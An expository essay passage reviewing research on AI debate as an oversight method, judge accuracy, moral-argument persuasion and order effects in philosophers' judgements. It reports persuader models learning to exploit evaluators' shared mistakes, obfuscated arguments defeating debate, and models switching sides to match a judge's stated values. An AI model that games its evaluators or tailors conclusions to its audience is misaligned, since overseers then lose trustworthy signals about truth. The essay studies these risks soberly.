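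Researchers use AI judges partly because human judging takes so much time. Even a training run that needed only 10,000 verdicts would take almost 1,700 hours of work if a careful person spent ten minutes on each. A realistic test would also have to let the evaluators learn from their mistakes and let the persuader keep training against their improved judgement. The persuader might find new weaknesses faster than the evaluators could correct the old ones, or it might run out of wrong answers they would accept. None of these experiments followed both sides long enough to show which happens.

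## Whether opponents and other checks help judges find the truth

A developer who finds that a persuader has learned to exploit a judge can change the training, for example by adding a critic. A reader with a finished argument can only look for help before deciding, such as an opponent's reply, a second reader or a fact she can look up. Researchers have measured how useful such help is when nobody has trained the persuaders to win.

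### Two advisers or one

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about scientific and technical developments that few of them knew well. One question was whether the United States in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market, or paid for exploratory research and then decided that the idea was not viable. Each participant chose an answer and rated their confidence, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. A separate group questioned a single copy of the model, which argued for an assigned answer whether or not it was true.

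Among the 92 people who read a debate, the number who were right rose from 38 (41.3 per cent) beforehand to 53 (57.6 per cent) afterwards. Among the 80 who had a single adviser, it fell from 41 (51.3 per cent) to 39 (48.8 per cent).

Confusion alone doesn't explain the rise in correct answers after debate. There were only two statements to choose from, so people who guess are right half the time. Debates that merely confused everyone could therefore have moved a group that started at 41 per cent correct towards 50, but then people who had been right should have switched about as often as people who had been wrong. After a debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong changed their answer (35 per cent), compared with only 4 of the 38 who had been right (11 per cent). With a single adviser, people switched about equally often whether they had been wrong (41 per cent) or right (44 per cent).

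This is better evidence for the value of an opponent than the final scores, which differ by only nine points. A difference that small could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

### The beliefs judges start with

Carro and colleagues wanted about half of their participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject. If nearly everyone had known the subject, there would have been few mistakes to correct, and a high score after the debate might have reflected only what people already knew. So the researchers first asked a general question, such as whether anyone had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They wrote the false specific statements to fit the false general beliefs. Where too many people gave the same general answer, they removed some responses at random. The groups were still only roughly balanced, with 47 people holding the right general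 belief and 45 the wrong one in the debate group, but 48 and 32 in the single-adviser group.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with firmer opinions. Half of their 68 participants held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of them. The participants judged 121 factual claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with reference sources to cite. Participants could question them in both conditions, and the researchers analysed 448 sessions of each.

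| Judges | Right before and after a debate | Right before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, everyone | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |
| Right general belief | 62% → 70% | 60% → 58% |
| Wrong general belief | 20% → 44% | 38% → 34% |
| Rahman and colleagues, everyone | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Mainstream views | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical views | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |

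In the COVID-19 experiment, debate improved accuracy by about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. A single adviser made the mainstream group less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate, so among sceptics debate's advantage over a single adviser was only about five points and could be due to chance. The two groups started out almost equally accurate, so mainstream views were little help in judging particular claims. For example, someone can correctly believe that masks work without knowing how a homemade mask compares with a surgical one.

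In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who started with the wrong general belief gained the most from debate. However, they also had the most room to improve, and the changes within each group are too uncertain to rely on separately. Even after the debate, these people were right less than half the time. A mistaken background belief makes the false side's case sound more plausible, and an opponent only partly makes up for that.

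Rahman and colleagues also analysed separately the sessions in which a single adviser disagreed with the participant. Advisers who were right persuaded 75 per cent of the participants who had been wrong, while advisers who were wrong persuaded 51 per cent of those who had been right. This ratio of about 1.5 is similar to those in the earlier experiments with reasoning questions, even though these participants had strong opinions about the subject.

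### Checking a criticism or taking it on trust

An opponent can point to a flaw, but the judge still has to decide what to make of the criticism. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied how AI judges do this. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model, acting as a critic, then read the solution and said whether it agreed. A weaker model judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, the judge also heard the solver argue for its solution without a critic. Neither the solver nor the critic had to defend an assigned answer.

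The researchers scored the judges with a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. In three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points, though in one of them the gain was only 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Most of the improvement came from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference.

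The pairings that succeeded were those in which the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Suppose a program should find the largest number in a list, and the critic objects that it returns 0 when every number is negative. The judge can check this by working through the program with −3 and −5. A judge who instead decides whether to believe the critic or the solver, who denies the fault, is treating the objection as testimony and is back to judging who sounds more convincing.

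Elasky and colleagues reviewed the judges' written verdicts for signs that they had checked the solver's work themselves. In the successful pairings, at least nine in ten of the correct verdicts after a full debate showed such checking. In the other two pairings, the share fell when a critic was added, from 82 to 31 per cent in one and from 67 to 53 per cent in the other. These judges checked the work less once somebody else seemed to be doing it.

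It is hard to say which condition matters more, because there were only five pairings, and both conditions held in three and failed in the other two. The successful pairings also used the most capable models.

Still, the results suggest more exactly what competence the third-factor reply depends on. An evaluator with a good critic has to be able to test a specific objection, even when the critic seems to know more than she does. The critic's ability also limits how well she can do. The judges that benefited scored within three points of their critics, so they had taken on the critics' knowledge without adding much to it.

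In the successful pairings, letting the two sides go on to rebut each other almost never changed the verdict, because the critic's opening statement had already provided nearly all of the benefit. So an essay's reader might get most of the benefit of a debate from one good critical review, as long as she checks its claims.

Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate can make an AI judge less accurate if it can't make use of the arguments. GPT-5.2 was right 85 per cent of the time without the debates and 90 per cent with them, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent (a drop that could be chance), and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72 to 48 per cent. With the debates, Gemma was right 68 per cent of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 27 per cent when it came second.

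### Adding more judges

An evaluator can also ask what other people concluded. If three judges are each right 60 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 65 per cent of the time. But if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, taking the majority view lowers accuracy to 35 per cent.

Carro and colleagues simulated voting by taking the answers of people who had separately read the same debate and sorting them into 72 groups of three. Before the debate, a vote weighted by confidence picked the true statement in 45.8 per cent of the groups. Afterwards it did so in 65.3 per cent, the best result for human judges in the experiment, while a simple majority vote reached 62.5 per cent. The results depended heavily on what members had believed at the start, as we would expect with voting. The weighted vote was right 86 per cent of the time when most members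 had started with the right general belief, and 44 per cent when most had started with the wrong one.

In another condition, people read a debate, answered, and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy stayed at about 62 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Groups do far better on the Wason card task, where a member who sees the answer can demonstrate it to the others. Members of these groups could not do that for questions such as what American aviation policy had been in the 1970s.

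Discussion among AI judges sometimes favoured the wrong side. The researchers built panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructing some copies to hold the right general belief and others the wrong one. Judges in the minority after the debate often switched to the majority's answer. In three-judge panels, outnumbered judges with the right general belief gave up a correct answer 26 per cent of the time, while outnumbered judges with the wrong one switched to the correct answer only 18 per cent of the time. This happened even though the judges with the right belief were slightly more confident.

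This might mean wrong positions were more persuasive within uniform panels, but the difference could be due to chance, and Carro and colleagues suggest that the copies with the wrong belief may simply have held to their instructions more firmly. In panels that mixed different models and gave them different personalities, the pattern reversed. With seven judges, those in the minority gave up right answers 11 per cent of the time and wrong answers 28 per cent of the time. A second opinion from somebody who thinks like the evaluator may therefore be worth little, especially if the two talk before both have made up their minds.

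### Narrowing the dispute

In the bridge example, the rival firm narrowed the dispute to one addition that the mayor could check. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried to get a similar benefit without a contest. They used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly scientific, on which two capable AI models disagreed and one was right. At each turn, the two models looked for the premise or step on which their disagreement depended, and each then kept its answer or adopted the other's. The exchange ended when they agreed or after five turns. A much weaker model then read it and gave the final answer.

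On average, the weak judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time with this procedure. They were right 49.2 per cent of the time when the advisers had to defend their original answers in a debate, and 57.0 per cent when the advisers gave their views independently. Without help, they were right about 20 per cent of the time.

These figures are weak evidence about whether a judge can settle a narrowed dispute, because the advisers nearly always reached agreement and left the judge only 12 disputes to decide. In the other cases, GPT-4o-mini, one of the two weak judges, adopted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The procedure worked because the advisers corrected each other, not because the judge checked the disputed point. A judge who always followed the better adviser in each pair would have been right 64.6 per cent of the time, though a real judge might not know which adviser was better.

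Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are generally honest, and they warn of "agreement traps", in which both advisers settle on a wrong answer and leave the judge no dispute to examine. For one of the pairs, the researchers also tried stronger judges, who did about three points better with debate than with collaboration. Those judges may have been able to learn from the disagreement.

### What each check asks of the evaluator

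| Check | What the evaluator has to do | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical verification | Put the claim in a form that a machine can test, and understand what a pass means | The test leaves out part of what she meant |
| An opponent | Test the objection instead of asking who sounds more reliable | Nobody can locate the flaw, or she can't follow the objection |
| Other judges | Collect their verdicts before they influence one another | Most of them share the same mistake |
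| Narrowing to a checkable point | Decide the point that remains | The parties agree on something false, or the point is still beyond her |

Mechanical verification requires the least judgement and gives the strongest guarantee, but it works only for claims that a machine can test, and somebody still has to choose the right test. When Elasky and colleagues examined debates about another set of programming problems, they found tests that did not match the written tasks, so a correct program could fail and an incorrect one could pass. The critics' arguments in these debates helped people correct the mechanical check.

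An opponent is useful on many more subjects, but the evaluator has to do more. Obfuscated arguments can defeat even a capable opponent, and a judge may respond to the wrong features of a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues' *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), a study with 369 participants, found that presentation alone moved verdicts about 9 percentage points towards the side that used it.

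Other judges can help an evaluator who doesn't know the subject, but they can't make up for their own ignorance of it. She needs some reason to think they are right more often than not, and feedback on their past answers would be a good one.

These checks work better together, because an opponent can tell the evaluator which fact is worth looking up. In the debate about supersonic flight, one side said that Concorde had begun carrying passengers in 1976. The other replied that nobody could ban something that did not functionally exist. A reader with an encyclopedia could quickly settle this, but Carro and colleagues told participants not to consult outside sources, so the participants had to weigh one assertion against the other. The judges in Khan and colleagues' debates about stories were better placed, because a tool verified the quotations.

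### When accuracy stays below 60 per cent

A rise from 41 to 58 per cent is large, and it matters to a developer who wants to know whether debate helps judges reach the right answer. Judges who are right only 58 per cent of the time can also be useful if the developer combines enough of their verdicts. If their mistakes were independent, the majority verdict of 101 such judges would be right about 94 per cent of the time.

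A reader deciding whether to trust her own conviction has only one verdict, and she can't infer from the size of the improvement how likely that verdict is to be right. If she is like the average participant after a debate, there is a 42 per cent chance that her verdict is wrong, and at least as high a chance that the argument behind it is unsound.

The next table converts accuracy into the likelihood ratios used in earlier examples. It treats each choice as accepting one claim and rejecting its opposite. As before, the last column assumes that one claim in ten is true and that the judge's error rate would be the same under that condition.

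| Human judges | Accuracy | Likelihood ratio | Probability that an accepted claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser, Carro and colleagues | 48.8% | 0.95 | 10% |
| Debate, Carro and colleagues | 57.6% | 1.4 | 13% |
| Debate and weighted vote, Carro and colleagues | 65.3% | 1.9 | 17% |
| Debate, Rahman and colleagues | 70.1% | 2.3 | 21% |

Participants' confidence was a misleading guide to their accuracy. After a debate, Carro and colleagues' participants were on average 68 per cent confident, about ten points more than their accuracy justified. Among people who heard a single adviser, confidence rose from 57 to 73 per cent, but accuracy did not improve. Hearing a single adviser was the condition most like reading a persuasive essay, and the confidence people gained from it was no evidence that they were right.

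Rahman and colleagues measured the same problem with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a person's stated probability of being right and the outcome, counted as 1 if she is right and 0 if wrong. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Participants scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser, which is worse than if they had always said 50 per cent.

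Readers' confidence after a debate still gave some indication of whether they were right. Carro and colleagues pooled the participants who had read a debate and found that just over a quarter were at least 85 per cent confident, and 75 per cent of those were right. A reader who feels that sure after hearing both sides has more reason to trust her verdict than the average accuracy suggests, though less than she thinks.

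The averages are low partly because the researchers looked for subjects on which many people start out wrong. A reader who already understands a subject should do better. In this experiment, people with the right general belief reached 70 per cent after a debate, and people with the wrong one reached 44 per cent. But both groups thought their general belief was right, so a reader can't assume that the higher figure applies to her unless she has some independent way to tell which group she belongs to.

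## Whether moral arguments are a special case

Most of the experiments described so far relied on an answer key. Nobody has one for moral questions, such as whether a man may break a promise to his uncle to earn an extra hundred dollars.

Some people conclude from this that being convinced is weaker evidence in ethics than elsewhere, because nothing outside the evaluators can correct them. Others conclude that a moral truth is whatever would convince someone who had reflected well enough, so persuasion and truth must ultimately coincide.

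### Training on philosophers' approval

Suppose a developer tries to make a language model good at moral philosophy by asking it for arguments, paying professional philosophers to grade them, and rewarding the model for high grades. This selects for arguments that persuade unusually well-qualified evaluators. The model will learn to write good arguments to the extent that philosophers recognize them, but it will also learn to exploit any mistakes that philosophers share.

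The same can happen in mathematics, but Kenton and colleagues could see when their solver's accuracy began to fall, because they had the correct answers. The developer would see only the philosophers' approval, so he could not tell whether the arguments were still improving.

*Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the worry that if people can't easily tell whether a philosophical position is correct, training AI to be better at philosophy may make it better at persuading them of false positions. A developer could respond by penalizing the model whenever it wins approval for a claim that somebody can prove false, in the hope that it becomes less persuasive about falsehoods in general. But the penalty applies only where such proofs exist, so the model might learn to be careful on those questions and remain just as persuasive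 on the rest.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, is more hopeful. In one plan the essay discusses, philosophers grade models on how well they reason, not on whether they reach the graders' conclusions. The resulting models then grade the next generation. The plan relies on people being able to recognize better philosophy than they can write, as a reader can see that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher without being able to match him. But excellent philosophers disagree, so recognizing their skill does not show whose conclusions are true. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ideal Kantian might be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than the ideal utilitarian, in which case grading their skill would never settle who was right.

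*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) ranks models by how well they judge philosophical criticism. The ranking largely matches the models' general reputations, with GPT-5 ahead of GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 ahead of Claude Opus 3, so this skill seems to grow with general ability. But the ratings can be wrong, and if a model makes the same mistake as the raters, the comparison counts it as a success.

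### What a proof can check

If the axioms are true, even an unlimited search cannot get a false theorem past a proof checker without bugs. So it is natural to ask how much of ethics formal proof can cover. Consider this argument:

1. An act is wrong if the person could have done something else that would do more good.
2. Instead of spending €300 on a weekend in Rome, Anna could give it to a malaria charity, which would do more good.
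3. So it is wrong for Anna to spend the €300 on a weekend in Rome.

A program can confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises. An economist can investigate the second premise, once someone has said what counts as good. But no program or measurement can confirm the first premise, and the argument is sound only if that premise is true. A reader who is more confident that the weekend is morally acceptable than that the first premise is true can accept the inference and reject the premise.

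According to the post on proofs, a typical proof in moral philosophy starts from plausible axioms and reaches a controversial conclusion. The reader must then either reject an axiom or accept the conclusion, and nothing in the proof settles which.

A puzzle adapted from Parfit shows how much freedom this leaves a persuader. Let a number measure how good a life is, with 100 for an excellent life and 1 for a life barely worth living. World A contains 100 people at level 100. World A+ contains the same people at the same level, plus 900 others at level 1. World B contains the same 1,000 people as A+, all at level 11. Many people find each of these claims plausible:

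- A is not better than A+, because adding people whose lives are worth living, at no cost to anyone else, does not make a world worse.
- B is better than A+, because it has the same people, slightly more well-being in total (11,000 against 10,900) and no inequality.
- A is better than B, because a hundred excellent lives are better than a thousand poor ones.
- If A is better than B, and B is better than A+, then A is better than A+.

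The claims can't all be true, because the last three imply that A is better than A+. Gustaf Arrhenius (2000) proved a more general result of this kind. A persuader can build four arguments from the claims, each using three of them as premises to conclude that the fourth is false. All four arguments are valid, so a proof checker would pass them, but at most one is sound, because an argument's premises are all true only if the claim it rejects is the only false one. The persuader can choose whichever argument the listener will like best, and the proof checker can't help the listener choose between them.

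Formal proof still makes her task easier. The persuader can no longer hide a gap in his reasoning, so she can concentrate on the premises. She also has to judge whether the proof is about anything important. The post on proofs describes a small trial in which the AI model Claude produced three impossibility proofs. One proved something fairly obvious and, as a commenter noticed, introduced an axiom it never used. In another, the result simply followed from how a term was defined. The third was a special case of a theorem that Amartya Sen proved in 1970.

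### When moral truth depends on the evaluator

Street's own view, constructivism, is that a person's judgement about what they have reason to do is true if it would survive scrutiny from the standpoint of their other values. On ideal-observer views, an act is instead right if a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of it.

*On the limits of idealized values* examines a related view, on which something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after being idealized. Idealization might give her full information, more intelligence and empathy, and consistent attitudes. The essay stresses that, on this view, the fact that she would value something makes it valuable. A realist could also agree that a fully informed person would value what is valuable, but on the grounds that its value would be one of the facts she knew.

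If such a view is correct, connecting moral attitudes with moral truth requires no third factor. A conclusion is then true for a person by definition if the right kind of reflection would lead her to accept it, even if a particular argument for it is bad.

But persuaders deal with actual people. Suppose a tired man reads an essay at midnight and becomes convinced that he owes nothing to the brother who once lent him money. If he remembered what his brother had given up to help him, he would reject the conclusion, so constructivism implies that it is false by his own standards. His conviction is as misleading as it would be if moral truth were independent of him, and a persuader who tests essays on tired readers can exploit such lapses.

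Bentham's Bulldog suggests that moral truth would be easier to discover if it depended on attitudes, because we can verify what people would care about in different circumstances. This is partly right, since the man can sleep on the essay, hear his brother's side, and see whether he still agrees. But nobody can observe what he would think with full information and unlimited intelligence. Bentham's Bulldog also points out that we cannot verify the theory that moral truth depends on idealized attitudes. If an evaluator accepts that theory only because a selected argument convinced her, she can't use it to explain why such arguments are trustworthy.

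### The order in which people reflect

Reflection might also lead the same person to different views depending on what she considers first. Philosophers have sometimes dismissed evidence of this because the experiments tested only laypeople. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this reply the expertise defence. It matters here because trained philosophers seem likely to be the most careful evaluators of moral arguments.

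In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) showed moral dilemmas to philosophers and others in different orders. The order affected all the groups to a similar degree. In a later experiment, reported in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they looked for conditions under which philosophers would do better. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

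Each participant read two stories about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In one, someone diverts it onto a track where it kills one person. In the other, someone either pushes a hiker in front of it or uses a lever to drop a person into its path. Of those who read about diverting and pushing, 24 per cent rated the two acts as morally alike if diverting came first, and 45 per cent if pushing came first. For diverting and dropping, the figures were 46 and 70 per cent. The order affected philosophers no less than other academics. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, the same change of order raised the share from 26 to 56 per cent, though Schwitzgebel and Cushman could not rule out chance as the reason this rise was larger than among other philosophers.

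A realist will say that whether the acts are morally alike can't depend on which one a person reads about first. Yet a persuader could raise agreement that pushing and diverting are alike by about 21 percentage points by describing the push first, without offering any argument.

Wording had an even larger effect. Philosophers chose between two responses to a disaster, one with a certain outcome and one with a risky outcome. The share who preferred the risky response was 32 per cent when the question described how many people each option would save and 79 per cent when it described how many would die, although the expected outcomes were the same.

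Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took roughly twice as long as the others, but the order and wording of the cases affected them just as much. A minute or two is still far less time than philosophers spend on a question they are writing about.

If the order of cases affects people's principles as well as their verdicts, its influence could last. Someone who reads about the push first might conclude that killing one person to save five is always wrong, and judge later cases by that rule. Someone who reads about the diversion first might adopt the doctrine of double effect, which says that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. Both could end up with consistent views that survive further scrutiny. The constructivist would then have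 to say that different things are true for each of them, or that neither view is determinately correct. Either way, a persuader who chose the order would have influenced the result.

The evidence that order changes which principles people endorse is mixed. In 2012, 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed double effect after one order and 46 per cent after the other. In the later experiment, the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither experiment followed people long enough to show whether they would settle on different views after years of reflection.

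A persuader may also change the values a person reflects with. Suppose a debt-collection firm teaches its recruits that pity for debtors is childish. A year later, one of them considers whether he may frighten a widow into paying, and none of his values count against it. The training taught him something true by his present values, but corrupted him by the values he had when he joined. The third-factor reply requires that a persuader not change the evaluator's standards, but under constructivism, whatever standards the firm leaves him with seem to determine what is morally true.

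A constructivist can answer that the recruit should ask whether, given his earlier values, he would have welcomed the change had he understood how the training worked. This test counts against the firm but not against a friend who showed him that his contempt for foreigners conflicted with his own ideas of fairness. But he can apply it only if he remembers, or wrote down, what he valued before the training.

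### Partial checks on moral claims

Realists can reply that an evaluator can catch moral mistakes without an external answer key by looking for inconsistency, testing an argument against clear cases, and seeing whether people who reason independently reach the same conclusion. Each of these checks becomes less useful if a persuader can prepare for it.

Inconsistent views cannot all be true. A politician who argues on Monday that promises are always binding, and on Tuesday that a better offer cancels them, has been wrong at least once. But consistent views may still be false, and a developer can train a model to be consistent. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a small model that researchers trained on moral dilemmas from literature, rewarding it for the quality of its arguments in a tournament it judged itself. After training, its verdicts depended less on the order of presentation.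 But it was more inclined to accept users' framing of a problem, no less inclined to flatter them on moral questions, and worse at interpreting fables. Philosophers' judgments in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments also depended on order, but reducing this effect did not make the model a better moral judge.

Clear cases are harder for a persuader to overcome. Suppose that one moral claim in ten is true, and that 40 per cent of false claims conflict with a conviction the evaluator would never abandon, such as that torturing children for fun is wrong. If she notices every conflict, no argument will convince her of those claims. If every true claim also has some argument that convinces her, at least about 16 per cent of the claims she accepts will be true even after an unlimited search for convincing arguments, compared with 10 per cent if she had no such convictions.

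However, a false conviction will block true claims just as firmly. People who were certain that some human beings were natural slaves could have used that certainty to reject every argument for abolition. Street would add that evolution may have shaped our firmest convictions too. Clear cases are also little help with many of the questions people want arguments about, such as how much weight to give to people who will live in a thousand years, and a persuader can choose to argue about those questions.

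Bentham's Bulldog describes a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman in which developers would build several highly capable AI systems that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. The developers would test the systems on questions with known answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask the best one about ethics. This would test the systems' reasoning without relying on moral beliefs. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the best way to reason about forecasts may not be the best way to reason about ethics, and that moral knowledge may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

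Agreement is good evidence for a moral conclusion if people could easily have disagreed. If a Buddhist monk, a Kantian philosopher and a trade unionist start from different premises and all conclude that a practice is cruel, the same mistake is unlikely to have misled all three. But their agreement is much weaker evidence if all three have read the same carefully tested essay.

Bentham's Bulldog would treat agreement between differently built AI systems as evidence that they were getting at the truth. In the same essay, Bentham's Bulldog predicts that AI systems will learn many human intuitions from human writing, and offers this as a reason to expect them to do well in ethics. To the extent that they learn these intuitions, the systems are not independent, and some of their agreement may reflect what people already believed.

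### Experiments on moral persuasion

None of the experiments on moral judgement directly measures whether an argument is sound, or even whether its conclusion is true. The experiments on order effects show that irrelevant factors can change moral verdicts. Others compare the effects of advice supported by different kinds of reasons, or of advice from people with different beliefs.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments in which people answered questions about everyday conflicts between self-interest and obligation. In one such conflict, somebody has agreed to sell an old laptop to his uncle for $200, then discovers he could get $300 online. In the third experiment, 663 people answered such a question on a 100-point scale, chatted with an AI adviser about other matters, and answered again after the adviser recommended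 the selfish choice.

The researchers varied only the reasons that came with the recommendation. One group read plausible reasons, such as that the uncle would probably understand. A second group read a neutral summary of the situation, and a third was told that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply.

| Reasons for the selfish choice | Average change in judgement |
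|---|---|
| Plausible | about 10 points towards it |
| None | 6.9 points towards it |
| Absurd | 6.9 points away from it |

The figure for plausible reasons follows from the combined result for the first two groups, whose average moved by 8.4 points. The difference between those two groups could be due to chance. People did notice the plausible reasons, since they rated them as better support and were more likely to say the advice had made them rethink. But there is no clear evidence that the reasons changed their judgements more than a bare recommendation did. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. They report that Krügel and colleagues (2026), using a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others, also found that adding a justification made no difference.

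If this is right, moral advice of this kind gives little support to the third-factor reply. Evaluators may reject nonsense but fail to distinguish a good argument from no argument. With reasoning puzzles, by contrast, a conversation persuaded people much more often than a bare hint. But the difference may not be due to the subject. The laptop advice was only four sentences long, readers had no chance to question it, and most of them could probably have thought of its reasons themselves. An argument that pointed out something new might have had more effect.

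Another of the paper's experiments, with 490 people, tested whether the adviser's record affected how persuasive it was. For half of them, the adviser had answered earlier questions badly, for example by recommending interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose colleagues weren't doing their share. People rated this adviser as much less trustworthy. Yet when it later gave sensible-sounding advice to be selfish, their judgements moved by about 18 points, as much as with the good adviser.

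For *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues put 300 mostly moral questions to four AI models and treated the answer each model gave most often as its belief. They kept the 145 questions on which rewording did not change any model's answer. The models then debated one another before a less capable AI judge, sometimes arguing for their own view and sometimes against it.

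All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. But when GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model, without knowing which matched that model's view, it tended to rate the arguments against that view as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also contained more evidence and examples. GPT-5's quality ratings were therefore a poor guide to whether an argument would persuade the judge.

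Carro and colleagues suggest that the result might mean it is harder to argue for something one does not believe. But the judge chose the same side of a given question about 85 per cent of the time, whichever models were debating, and the researchers infer that its prior beliefs mattered a good deal. If the judge usually shared the models' beliefs, a model that defended its own view was also defending what the judge already thought.

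In another part of the experiment, the models could choose which side to defend. When the researchers described a judge whose values conflicted with a model's view, the models often switched to the judge's side, but they seldom changed sides when given no information about the judge. A persuader who chooses conclusions this way gives people arguments for what they already believe, and people are least likely to notice flaws in those arguments.
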